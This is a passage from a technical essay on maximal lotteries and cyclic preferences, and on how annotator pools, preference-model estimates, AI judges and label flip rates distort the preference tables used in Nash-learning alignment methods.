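Each gamble beats the next one down the list, and e beats a by 85 to 15, so no gamble beats all the others. The maximal lottery for this table puts about 32 percent each on a and d, 12 percent each on b and c, and 11 percent on e. Six of the eight participants had cycles, all in the direction Tversky predicted, and five of those were statistically significant by his test. Participants found the cycles hard to believe. When Tversky explained transitivity to them, they were almost certain their preferences had been consistent.

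Regenwetter and colleagues dispute the result on two grounds. First, Tversky's test relied on a standard distribution that does not apply to hypotheses made up of inequalities. They report that when Iverson and Falmagne redid the analysis in 1985 with the correct distribution, only one of the violations remained significant. (A later Bayesian analysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson favoured Tversky's conclusion.) Second, a cycle in someone's choice probabilities does not show that they ever held cyclic preferences, as the example of the adviser illustrates.

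They therefore used the same inequality on triples that applies to a population of consistent rankers to test whether each participant could have had a consistent ranking at every moment, possibly a different one each time. Six of Tversky's eight participants broke the inequality, but only one by more than chance could explain. They also ran a new version of the experiment with 18 unscreened students, who each made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in three sets of five gambles. Only one student significantly broke the inequality, in two of the three sets. The test was reasonably sensitive, rejecting 77 percent of 1,000 randomly chosen tables that broke the inequality in simulations.

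This is good evidence that most people are not confused at any given moment, but it doesn't show that they have a single best option. The adviser passes the test, yet her maximal lottery mixes three places. Iverson and Falmagne's result is more relevant to whether people have a single best option, because it concerns whether the probabilities themselves cycle. With only 20 choices per pair, an estimated probability near one half has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so for most of Tversky's participants the data can't rule out that one gamble really did beat all the others.

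### A best gamble for someone whose choices cycle

Suppose someone's probabilities do cycle, with the margins from the earlier example: 0.6 for a over b, 0.6 for b over c and 0.4 for c over a. This person has no best option, because for each option there is another they would usually choose over it, but they can still have a best gamble among the three.

In 1982 Peter Fishburn, who also developed maximal lotteries, worked out a theory of choice that allows for such people. The person compares gambles by the same sum of p(a)·q(b)·φ(a,b) that Brandl and Brandt use for individuals, but φ can be any size instead of only 1, 0 or −1. The theory is called skew-symmetric bilinear utility, skew-symmetric because φ(b,a) = −φ(a,b) and bilinear because the sum is a weighted average in p and in q. Ordinary expected utility is the special case φ(a,b) = u(a) − u(b), where the sum is the expected utility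 of p minus that of q. This special case rules out the cycles that the general theory allows.

A best gamble is one to which the person prefers no other, so its sum must be at least zero against every q. This is the definition of a maximal lottery with φ in place of M. If φ equals the person's own margins, a best gamble is a maximal lottery for those margins, and the minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. The person in the example would not swap 0.375 on a, 0.25 on b and 0.375 on c for any other gamble. The calculation is the same as for an electorate, but it uses one person's preferences instead of votes.

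Blavatskyy's *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner* gives one reason why φ should equal the margins. It studies the rule that Brandl and Brandt arrived at for individuals, which is to prefer whichever gamble is more likely to give the better outcome. Blavatskyy derives this rule from five axioms: completeness, continuity, a preference for gambles that are better at every level, a weak form of independence, and "fanning-in". Fanning-in requires small probabilities of intermediate outcomes to matter less as the best or the worst outcome becomes nearly certain. This makes φ the same size for every pair, so only the direction of each preference counts.

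In Blavatskyy's theory the person ranks the outcomes consistently, so their best gamble is the top outcome for certain. The theory can be extended to someone whose choices between the outcomes vary by having them choose between one option drawn from p and one drawn from q. As in the version for groups, the chance that they pick the option from p is the average of P(a over b), with a drawn from p and b from q. Someone who wants the gamble that is more likely to win has φ = M.

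People sometimes seem to choose the gamble that is more likely to win, even when this makes their preferences cyclic. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2016) designed lotteries for which this rule could produce a cycle. They found that a cycle could be the most common pattern, even after they considered explanations based on consistent preferences with random variation.

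The weak point is inferring how much someone cares from how often they choose an option. In one of Agranov and Ortoleva's questions, one gamble paid 17 tokens for certain and the other paid 17 or 18. Almost everyone chose the second every time, although it was worth only two and a half cents more on average. On the hard questions, the same students switched between gambles that differed by much more. If φ measured what was at stake, it would be larger on the hard questions than on this one. In a cycle, this changes the lottery, because its weights depend on the sizes of φ. Someone who cares only about which option in each pair is better, and not by how much, would want each option with probability one third instead of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375.

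An old objection to cyclic preferences themselves is that they can be exploited. If someone prefers b to a, c to b and a to c, a trader could charge them a little for each swap until they are back at the option they started with, with less money. According to Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010), most theorists conclude that such preferences are irrational, though Fishburn is one of the exceptions. Tversky also doubted that they must be irrational, because comparing options one feature at a time saves effort and usually gives good results. The gambles in the experiment were chosen to exploit this shortcut.

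The maximal lottery only partly answers the objection. Before the draw, the person has no reason to pay for a swap, because they don't prefer any other gamble to the one they have. But if they draw b, they would rather have a. A language model that samples one response and shows it to the user has already made the draw.

### When the randomness is error about a fact

Some comparisons have a correct answer. If an annotator is asked repeatedly which of two proofs is valid and says "the first" 6 times out of 10, the variation is due to error. The Marquis de Condorcet analysed this kind of error in 1785, for voters who are each more likely to be right than wrong. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, gives an example with 100 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time. A split of 55 votes for a and 45 for b is about 58 times as likely when a is better as when b is.

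The same arithmetic applies to one person who judges the question 100 times, if the judgments are independent. Independence is less plausible for one person than for a group, because someone who has misunderstood a proof will probably misunderstand it each time they are asked.

With three or more options, Condorcet's method selects the ranking most likely to be correct. If every vote is independently right with the same probability, above one half, this is the ranking that agrees with the most votes, counted pair by pair. Young illustrates this with Condorcet's example of 60 voters, and supposes that they are judging which policy cuts crime most per dollar: hiring more police (a), longer prison sentences (b) or training for ex-convicts (c). The voters prefer a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The ranking b, c, a has the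 most support, with 42 + 35 + 27 = 104 votes, followed by a, b, c with 100.

The maximal lottery gives a very different recommendation. The margins are in the ratio 6 : 24 : 10, and the weight formula puts 60 percent on a, the option that comes last in the likeliest ranking. Option a gets so much because the largest margin is in the contest between the other two. If each judgment is right 60 percent of the time and all six rankings were equally likely beforehand, the chance that each policy is truly the best can be worked out from the same counts:

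| Policy | Weight in the maximal lottery | Chance of being the best |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| b | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| c | 0.15 | less than 0.001 |

Always choosing b gives an 84 percent chance of picking the best policy, while a draw from the lottery gives 31 percent. No mixture could do better than b, because a mixture's chance of picking the best policy is an average of its members' chances. A mixed lottery therefore needs a justification other than its chance of picking the best policy.

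The option at the top of the likeliest ranking is not always the best single choice. Young (1988) points out in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that Borda's rule, which adds up each option's votes across all its contests, sometimes gives a better estimate of the best option. Here Borda's rule also picks b, with 69 votes to 58 for a and 53 for c. Condorcet's method and the maximal lottery differ only when there is a cycle. When one option beats all the others, it comes first in the likeliest ranking and gets all the weight in the lottery.

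A defender of the lottery can reply that many comparisons have no correct answer. Young calls this the relativist view, in which people disagree because they have different values, and contrasts it with Condorcet's rationalist view, in which they disagree because some are mistaken about a shared aim. Nobody is mistaken about whether blue is nicer than red, or whether a condolence letter should mention the cause of death. Votes on such questions can't be used to estimate a true ranking, because there isn't one, so the calculation above doesn't show which option to choose.

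For a single person, this reply works only if there is no fixed ranking behind the choices. Someone can have a fixed ranking and still report it badly because they are tired or reading too fast, and their answers are then only evidence about that ranking. If such a person had answered each of the three questions 60 times, with the same counts as Condorcet's voters and errors as frequent and independent as theirs, b would again be their likely favourite and the lottery would usually give them something else. Any cycle in their answers would come from asking too few times, because their true choice probabilities cannot cycle when the error rate is below one half.

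## The probability as a preference model's estimate

For most pairs of responses that a language model could write, nobody has counted votes or recorded how one person tends to choose. Methods like NLHF still need a probability for every pair that comes up in training, and under the model-estimate reading, that probability is the preference model's output. How closely the output matches anyone's preferences depends on who supplied the labels and how the developers trained the preference model.

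### Fitting a model to single labels

Munos and colleagues trained preference models to compare summaries of Reddit posts. They started from a pretrained language model and a prompt that described it as an expert rater, showed it a text and two summaries, and asked it to output 1 or 2. They then took the network's raw score for one arbitrarily chosen token and used a logistic function to turn it into a number between 0 and 1, which did not yet depend on the annotators' judgments.

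They then adjusted the network to fit 92,820 human comparisons. Each record contains a text, the summary that the annotator preferred and the summary that the annotator rejected. The cross-entropy loss on a record is

−log P(preferred over rejected).

If the model gave the preferred summary a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 2.30 at 0.1, so it is largest when the model is confident and wrong. The records don't include the annotator's identity, so if two records for the same pair have different preferred summaries, the model can't distinguish between two people disagreeing and one person changing their mind.

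Suppose that a fraction q of the labels on some pair favour a. The average loss on that pair is

−q·log P − (1 − q)·log(1 − P),

which is lowest at P = q. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the output is therefore the share of labels that favour a. That share is a weighted average over annotators:

P(a over b) = Σ w_i(a,b)·P_i(a over b),

where P_i is the chance that annotator i picks a, and w_i(a,b) is the fraction of the labels on this pair that annotator i supplied. P_i is 0 or 1 for someone with a fixed preference and somewhere in between for someone who wavers. Both kinds of variation go into the sum, and the model learns only the total.

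This average matches Munos and colleagues' reading of P, the chance that a random human prefers a, only if annotators label each pair in the same proportions as they occur in the population. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) defines the pooled probability with equal weights, the special case where everyone labels every pair equally often.

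Munos and colleagues claim that preference models have an advantage over reward models because the optimum, unlike a reward model's scores, doesn't depend on which prompts and responses the dataset contains. The optimum does depend on who labelled them, however. If a company sends medical answers to nurses and jokes to students, its choice of responses also determines who labels them.

The finished 3-billion-parameter model agreed with about 78 percent of the labels in a test set of high-confidence comparisons, compared with 76 percent for a reward model of the same size. It counted as agreeing if it gave the annotator's choice a probability of at least 0.5, so 0.51 and 0.99 scored the same. This is a reasonable test of whether the model predicts which option the annotator chose, but it doesn't test how far from 0.5 the probability should be.

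### Unequal labelling

Even a perfectly trained model's estimates can form a cycle when a population has a clear winner. Suppose 60 percent of the population rank the options a, b, c, 20 percent rank them b, c, a, and 20 percent rank them c, a, b. Then 80 percent prefer a to b and 60 percent prefer a to c, so a is the Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery always picks it.

Now suppose that the three groups label two of the pairs in proportion to their size, but the first group supplies only 30 percent of the labels on a and c, perhaps because few of its members were working when that batch went out. Everyone in the other two groups prefers c to a, so c wins 70 percent of the labels:

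| Preference | Share of the population | Share of the labels | Margin in the pooled table |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| b over c | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| c over a | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

These margins, the same as in the earlier worked example, give weights of 0.375 for a, 0.25 for b and 0.375 for c. The population would choose a over either alternative, but the lottery picks b or c 62.5 percent of the time. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would reduce the uncertainty in the model's estimates without correcting them.

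The label shares add up to 2.3. A population of consistent rankers can produce a total of at most 2, so a developer who checked the total would notice a problem. The check would miss the problem if the first group were equally underrepresented on every pair. For example, if that group supplies 30 percent of the labels on each pair and the other two groups supply 35 percent each, the shares are 0.65, 0.65 and 0.7, which add up to exactly 2. The weights are then 0.3 for a, 0.4 for b and 0.3 for c. Option b now has the largest weight, although only a fifth of the population ranks it first.

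A developer who knew which group each annotator belonged to could repair the original table by reweighting. If the developer counts each of the first group's labels on a and c twice, and every other label on that pair as four sevenths of a label, the share for a returns to 0.6. The developer can't do this with records that list only a text, a winner and a loser.

### Other influences on the estimate

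A preference model also has to generalize from pairs it has seen to similar ones, and it can't treat two responses differently if it represents them in the same way. Dong and colleagues study this for reward models. In effect, a model replaces each pair's probability with the average over all the pairs it represents identically. In one of their examples, response 1 beats response 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each with probability 2/3. A model that represents only one of the responses' two features can't distinguish 1 from 3. Response 2 beats 1 with probability 1/3 and beats 3 with probability 2/3, so the model estimates the average, 1/2, for both pairs. It also estimates 1/2 for 1 against 3, so the cycle disappears and every lottery is maximal.

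Either kind of model needs both features to distinguish all three responses. With them, a pairwise preference model can reproduce the cycle, but a reward model still can't.

Poor calibration is another source of error. A model is calibrated if, among all the pairs to which it gives 0.7, people choose the first response 70 percent of the time. Even a calibrated model can be wrong about individual pairs, since the right values could be 0.9 for half of those pairs and 0.5 for the other half. Many models are overconfident or underconfident. If an overconfident model doubled the log-odds of every entry, 0.8 would become 0.94 and 0.7 would become 0.84. The same option would win each pair, but the weights in the example would change from 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375 to about 0.36, 0.28 and 0.36. Annotators who mark the wrong response by mistake pull the estimates toward 0.5.

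A preference model is more likely to make errors on responses unlike those in its training data, and NLHF moves the language model toward such responses. Munos and colleagues mention this as a reason to keep the language model close to the reference model. They also trained one language model only against a fixed copy of its starting point. According to a separate AI judge, it beat that copy 94 percent of the time but lost to all twelve other models in the comparison. They suspect it overfitted to the preference model.

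The order of the responses can matter too. A network takes one response before the other, and its design doesn't ensure that P(a over b) and P(b over a) add up to 1. (The loss requires this, because otherwise a network that always output 1 would score perfectly.) Suppose a model estimates P(a over b) as 0.9 when a comes first, and P(b over a) as 0.7 when b comes first. Averaging the two orders gives P(a over b) = (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6. The table is now consistent, but an entry near 0.5 could reflect a strong bias toward whichever response comes first, since a model that always chose the first response would end up with 0.5 everywhere.

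Finally, some developers collect several labels per comparison and keep only the majority's choice. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, treats the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer when scoring AI judges, so on a question with two options a split of 51 to 49 counts the same as 99 to 1. Used on training data, this step discards the shares. If three people label each pair and a share q of the population prefers a, the majority label favours a with probability

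q³ + 3q²(1 − q),

which turns 0.6 into 0.65 and 0.8 into 0.90. With very many labels per pair, every margin becomes 1 or −1. A three-option cycle then gets equal weights, as in Kreweras's version of the rule, whatever the original shares were.

### How the mix of annotators moves the lottery

Khalaf and colleagues show how sensitive a maximal lottery can be to the makeup of the annotator pool. In their example, people who write prompts in English prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3 and model 1 to model 3, each by a margin of 0.6. People who write in Spanish have the same preferences except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, also by 0.6. If a fraction α of the pool writes in English, the pooled margin of model 1 over model 3 is 0.6(2α − 1), and the other two margins stay at 0.6.

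When α is above one half, model 1 beats both others and gets all the weight. Below one half there is a cycle, and the weights of models 1, 2 and 3 are in the ratio 1 : (1 − 2α) : 1. A drop from 51 to 49 percent English therefore changes the lottery from always picking model 1 to picking models 1 and 3 about half the time each.

A robust lottery is their proposed solution. It uses a separate margin matrix for each group and allows the groups' weights to differ from those in the data. A number ρ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the total weight can move from some groups to others. The robust lottery is the distribution p that maximizes

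min over w, min over q, of the expected margin of p against q,

where w ranges over the allowed group weights and q over all opposing lotteries. At ρ = 0 this is the ordinary maximal lottery for the pooled table. At ρ = 1 the lottery has to do as well as it can even if everyone belongs to a single group.

For the English and Spanish groups with ρ = 1, the solution is to pick model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third of the time. Its worst expected margin is −0.2, which corresponds to a win rate of 40 percent. Always picking model 1 would win only 20 percent of the time against model 3 in the Spanish group. Both groups prefer model 1 to model 2, but model 2 still gets a third of the weight because it does better than model 1 against model 3.

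The researchers also tested the method on votes from LMArena, a public website where people submit a prompt, read answers from two language models and vote for the better one. They used 37,109 votes from April to July 2025, covering 23 models and prompts in English (about 71 percent of the votes), Polish, Russian and Chinese. The ordinary maximal lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery divided its weight among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back from the calculation, increasing ρ improved the win rate in the worst-performing language and slightly lowered it in the best.

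Some of the differences between languages could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash on English prompts but lost to it in the other three languages, making this one of the pairs whose results differed most between languages. But there were only 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese comparisons for this pair. The researchers smoothed the counts to compensate. Smoothing usually adds an imaginary win to each side, so a 4 to 1 result has a margin of 0.43 instead of 0.6. This is sensible, but it shrinks the margins of rarely compared pairs more than others, which can change the weights in a cycle.

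Khalaf and colleagues give a formula for choosing ρ when the only uncertainty about the group weights is sampling error. For four groups and 37,109 votes at 95 percent confidence, ρ is about 0.025. Choosing a much larger ρ requires believing that the people who vote on LMArena differ from the people the lottery is for, which may well be true but can't be established from vote counts.

Computing each group's margins separately also prevents the error in the table of a, b and c, if the groups capture the disagreement that matters. LMArena's data distinguish people only by the language of their prompts, so English speakers who disagree are still pooled. Robust lotteries also do not satisfy population consistency, one of the two axioms that single out maximal lotteries.

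### AI judges

Some developers do not use human labels. In Swamy and colleagues' algorithm, the preference function can be a trained preference model, a person who answers during training, or a language model prompted to compare two outputs. The mathematics is the same in each case, but a probability from an AI judge can mean several things.

One method is to ask the same judge about the same pair many times. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) had the language model GPT-6 Luna play students with different tastes in tutoring. For each student and pair of answers, they sampled 16 choices, four for each combination of answer order and labels, and averaged the log-odds. If the resulting probability is 0.6, one simulated student's choice depends partly on chance or presentation. This applies the individual-choice reading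 to a machine, so 0.6 is not a share of students.

The tests for individuals also apply to language models. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether a single ranking of seven moral principles can explain a model's choices. The model must choose in line with the ranking at least half the time on every pair to meet the weaker standard, and at least 90 percent of the time to meet the stricter one. Meeting the weaker standard is enough for a maximal lottery to settle on the top option. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that several hidden rankings predict a model's choices better than one does, in experiments that varied the order, wording and labels of the questions. Such a model is like the adviser whose favourite meeting place depends on the day, and its probabilities could form a cycle even if it made no errors.

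A probability can also come from one judge comparing many different texts. Munos and colleagues evaluated 14 language models by having PaLM 2 Large, a bigger model, compare 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of models. A result of 0.6 means that one model's summary won 60 percent of the comparisons, and the judge may have been certain every time. One model, trained with NLHF against a blend of itself and the reference model, beat all 13 others, the closest by 53 to 47, which makes it the Condorcet winner according to this judge's comparisons.

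A panel of judges looks more like an electorate, since the probability is the share of judges that prefer a. But the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges built from five open-weight models and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. For n judges with average correlation r, the number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of information is

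n / (1 + (n − 1)·r),

which is about 3.5 in this case. Three stronger judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

Kohli's nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges on the main dataset. All nine agreed on 319 of its 1,000 questions, and they matched the human majority on 91 percent of these. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimous and wrong. This correlation matters because developers use the panel as a substitute for people, and a unanimous vote looks like much stronger evidence about people than it is. It would not matter if the nine models were the population of interest, since voters are allowed to think alike.

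The method that takes the least computation is to have one judge state a probability. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) does this with a single query that describes a traveller and asks for a distribution over destinations. It tests whether the distribution is reproducible and coherent, which doesn't require it to match any real travellers. The wording of the request matters a great deal, because a judge can correctly answer 0.6 to "what share of people would prefer a?" and 0.95 to "how sure are you that a is better?"

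Developers can also read a probability directly from the network's scores for the next token, but probabilities obtained this way are often too extreme. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that they are usually much more concentrated than human opinion. It uses stated percentages instead, because Meister and colleagues had found that these worked better. If the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, the verdict token's probability also depends on that reasoning, and can be close to 1 even when a fresh attempt would reach the opposite verdict.

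High confidence doesn't show that a question is one-sided either. In an example from *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), a panel of judges assessed the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence contained a general refutation and a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel could have answered that the evidence conflicted, but it rejected the claim with an average confidence of 0.96.

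### The case for using the estimate

The main argument for accepting the model's estimate as the probability is that no other complete table of pairwise preferences exists. A list of 1,000 candidate answers to one prompt has 499,500 pairs, and very few prompts will ever have that many labels. Halpern and colleagues explain that linear programming can compute the lottery for a fixed list once every margin is available. Open-ended training instead uses self-play on responses the language model has just written, so no annotator could have labelled them in advance. Munos and colleagues trained each of their models this way for 10,000 steps.

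The estimate is also less sensitive to individual labelling mistakes. If a pair has a single label and the annotator misread one of the responses, a table of raw counts contains a 0 where it should perhaps contain 0.8. A preference model also uses similar comparisons, and if it effectively averages 400 of them, random error in the labels shifts the result by only about 2.5 percentage points. For a pair that nobody has compared, an estimate based on similar pairs is usually a better guess than the tie recorded in Khalaf and colleagues' table.

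Some evidence suggests that a model can stand in for a person about as well as another person can. Two of the three researchers behind the tutoring experiment judged 204 comparisons, trying to predict what the described student would prefer. They agreed with each other 70 percent of the time, and the AI judge agreed with one of them 74 percent of the time and with the other 73 percent. The difference is within the margin of error. The students were imaginary, so the result shows that the judge interprets a description much as people do, but not how often real students would choose each answer.

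### An electorate without voters

The most serious objection is that an estimated table may not describe the preferences of any actual people. In the example of unequal labelling, the first group makes up 60 percent of the voters in the contest between a and b but 30 percent in the contest between a and c, so no single population votes in all three contests. For a pair that nobody has compared, the model estimates the votes from people's comparisons of other responses, and with an AI judge there may be no human votes.

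This weakens the usual argument for the lottery. Swamy and colleagues argue that it can't please everyone but never leaves a significant part of the population consistently unhappy. That is a good reason to use it if the table records a population's preferences. If the table comes from a prompted language model, the lottery still has an expected margin of at least zero against every alternative, but only according to that model's estimates.

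Someone could defend the model's estimates by comparing them to opinion polls, which also weight respondents and fill gaps with statistical models but are still treated as information about the public. The comparison is fair when a developer has decided which population the table should describe, sampled annotators from it and checked the model's probabilities against many people's answers to the same pairs. The 78 percent accuracy of Munos and colleagues' model can't replace that last check, because it measures only whether the output falls on the correct side of 0.5.

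After choosing a population, one would still have to decide how to count people whose choices vary. In the weighted average, someone who picks a on 6 occasions out of 10 adds 0.6 of a vote to a and 0.4 to b, while a headcount would give the whole vote to a.

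## How inconsistent annotators produce near-ties

When an annotator who firmly prefers a marks b by mistake, a table of pooled labels counts that answer against their own preference. Enough of these mistakes can make a clear majority look like an almost even split. To calculate the size of this effect, suppose that every annotator has a stable preference on each pair but sometimes reports the opposite, with a probability e called the flip rate. For example, an annotator who reads both responses carefully half the time and guesses the other half has a flip rate of 0.25, because half of the guesses are wrong.

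### The same flip rate for everyone

Let p be the share of people who prefer a. A label favours a if it comes from someone who prefers a and reports it correctly, or from someone who prefers b and flips, so

observed share for a = (1 − e)·p + e·(1 − p).

Subtracting the observed share for b gives

observed margin = (1 − 2e) × headcount margin.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) both present training methods that start from this formula. Flips shrink the margin but can't reverse it as long as e is below 0.5. At 0.5, the labels carry no information about anyone's preference.

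A flip rate of 0.25 halves every margin in the table, so a 60/40 split looks like 55/45. Scaling all margins equally doesn't change the maximal lottery, so with unlimited labels these errors would do harm only in regularized NLHF.

The harm comes from having a limited number of labels. For n labels, the 95 percent margin of error on an observed share near one half is about 0.98/√n. To settle which option leads, this has to be smaller than the distance between the observed share and one half. Flips multiply that distance by 1 − 2e, so the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². For a headcount of 60 to 40:

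| Flip rate | Observed share for a | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 96 |
| 0.10 | 0.58 | 150 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 384 |
| 0.40 | 0.52 | 2,401 |
| 0.45 | 0.51 | 9,604 |

With these numbers of labels, a developer gets a clear result only about half the time. Getting one four times out of five takes roughly twice as many labels at every flip rate.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

A developer who knows the flip rate, e, can undo the shrinkage. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) does this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as (1 − e) times the ordinary loss minus e times the loss with the label reversed, all divided by (1 − 2e). The formula fails at a flip rate of 0.5 because the divisor is zero. The correction restores the right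 margin on average, but it magnifies the sampling error by the same factor, so it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

In practice nobody knows the flip rate exactly. *Provably Robust DPO* chooses it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. Wang and colleagues prove that for their method, assuming too high a rate does no harm. Their proof assumes that one response in each pair is preferred with probability 1, which rules out a divided public.

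When the public is divided, assuming too high a rate exaggerates the majority. If q is the observed share and ê the assumed flip rate, the corrected share is

(q − ê) / (1 − 2ê),

or 0 or 1 if the result falls outside that range. For an observed share of 0.55, assuming the correct rate of 0.25 gives back 0.60. Assuming 0.40 gives 0.75, and assuming 0.45 gives 1, so a population split 60 to 40 looks unanimous.

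In a cycle, assuming too high a flip rate can also change the lottery. Suppose flips at a rate of 0.25 have turned shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 into 0.65, 0.65 and 0.6, which doesn't change the lottery. A developer who assumes a rate of 0.40 will correct all three shares to 1 and get equal weights, which is worse than making no correction.

### Flip rates that vary by pair

Xu and colleagues argue that assuming a fixed flip rate is unrealistic, because the chance of an error depends on what the annotator is reading. Long responses take more effort to compare, and unusual wording is harder to follow. Their method estimates a separate flip rate for each pair from the lengths of the responses, how predictable the text is under a language model, and the difference in the responses' rewards. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) makes a similar assumption about a task in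 which annotators judge which of two preferences is stronger. It simulates errors that are more common when the two preferences are about equally strong, and calls this more realistic than uniform noise.

If everyone has the same flip rate on a given pair, and that rate is below 0.5, the margin keeps its sign. A Condorcet winner therefore stays a Condorcet winner, even if the rates differ between pairs. In a cycle, different rates can change the lottery's weights, because those depend on the relative sizes of the margins.

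Suppose that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by a margin of 0.4, so the lottery gives each option a probability of one third. (These margins are slightly too large for a population of consistent rankers, but margins of 0.3 would give the same weights throughout.) Now suppose that a and b are long, similar responses, and annotators have a flip rate of 0.45 on that pair but make no mistakes on the other two. The margin between a and b falls to 0.04. The weights of a, b and c are then in the ratio 0.4 : 0.4 : 0.04, or 0.476, 0.476 and 0.048.

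Option c has lost nearly all its weight, although no comparison involving c has changed. Its weight is proportional to the margin between a and b, which shrinks when annotators choose inconsistently between them.

This result assumes unlimited labels. With only 100 labels on a and b, and an expected share of 0.52 for a, b has about a 31 percent chance of getting more labels than a. If it does, b appears to beat both other options, and the maximal lottery gives it all the weight. There is also a 7 percent chance of an exact tie, in which case any mixture of a and b that gives b at least half the weight is a maximal lottery. Brandl and colleagues show that profiles with more than one maximal lottery are a negligible share of all possible profiles, but with small even numbers of labels they are quite common.

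Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, call this problem "fragile consensus". They generated 60 artificial prompts, each with three responses in a cycle, where one margin was between 0.03 and 0.08 and the other two were between 0.5 and 0.8. They compared ordinary Nash learning, which takes the table as given, with a robust version that optimizes for the worst table within a certain distance of the observed one. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, summed over all pairs. Reversing the small margin requires a distance of at most about 0.003.

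When the table could move by up to 0.2, ordinary Nash learning's worst-case win rate, adjusted for regularization, was about 0.032 below the best achievable. Robust training closed 96 percent of this gap. But a policy trained to withstand a distance of 0.4 did worse on average than ordinary Nash learning when the table moved by no more than 0.1.

In all 60 tables the shares around the cycle add up to more than 2, so no population of consistent rankers could have produced them. The experiment is therefore more informative about preference models, whose estimates can exceed that limit. A developer also has to allow for flips when choosing the distance. A distance that covers only sampling error shrinks as labels accumulate, but the gap that flips create does not. In the example with a, b and c, the true table is 0.067 away from the observed one even with unlimited labels.

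### Flip rates that vary by person

Differences between people can reverse a majority even with unlimited data. Write s for an annotator's stable preference, with s = 1 for a and s = −1 for b. If their flip rate is e, the average of their answers is

(1 − e)·s + e·(−s) = (1 − 2e)·s,

and the pooled margin is the average of this over all annotators. Noise therefore acts as a voting weight of 1 − 2e. Someone with a flip rate of 0.05 has 0.9 of a vote, and someone with a flip rate of 0.45 has 0.1.

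Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a but pick it with a probability of only 0.55, while the other 40 percent prefer b and pick it with a probability of 0.95. The pooled share for a is

0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.35.

People prefer a by 60 to 40, but the labels favour b by 65 to 35. Collecting more labels from the same people only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Much smaller differences in flip rate can also hide the majority. If the flip rate is 0.2 among people who prefer a and 0.05 among people who prefer b, the pooled share is exactly 0.5.

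Differences in flip rates do this only when they are related to what people prefer. In general,

observed margin = (1 − 2ē) × headcount margin − 2·Cov(e, s),

where ē is the average flip rate and Cov(e, s) is the covariance between flip rates and preferences. If careless annotators are equally common on both sides, the covariance is zero and the pooled margin shrinks as if everyone had the average rate.

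The voting weights also matter when there are more than two options. In the example by Khalaf and colleagues, model 1 is the Condorcet winner as long as more than half the annotators write in English. Suppose 55 percent do, and their flip rate is 0.2, while the Spanish speakers' is 0.05. The English speakers then have a total weight of 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33, against 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 for the Spanish speakers. The pooled table has a cycle, and the lottery gives models 1 and 3 about 48 percent each, although it should always pick model 1.

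Ahmed and colleagues tested what happens when the weights of groups change. They used continuations of film reviews and three simulated types of annotator, who preferred thorough, concise or balanced text. They trained on an equal mixture of the three types and then varied the mixture. In 77 to 99 percent of the new mixtures, depending on the settings, the robust policy had at least even odds of being preferred to the policy from ordinary Nash learning. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how large the robust policy's advantage was.

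Whether unequal weights are a problem depends partly on why some people flip more. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, so people choose less consistently when they care less about the difference. In this model, picking a with probability 0.55 corresponds to log-odds of 0.20, and picking b with probability 0.95 corresponds to log-odds of 2.94. The minority in the example would then care roughly 15 times as much as the majority, and whether the reversal is a flaw or an improvement would depend on what the lottery is supposed to guarantee. If the majority flip more because they are tired or paid by the label, how often they flip doesn't measure how much they care.

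### Indifferent people who flip coins

Someone who has no preference between a and b and picks one at random adds half a vote to each on average. This doesn't affect the margin. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use this fact in a corollary to their main theorem. If people who are indifferent are equally likely to select either option, the probability that a person selects a is

P(prefers a) + ½·P(is indifferent),

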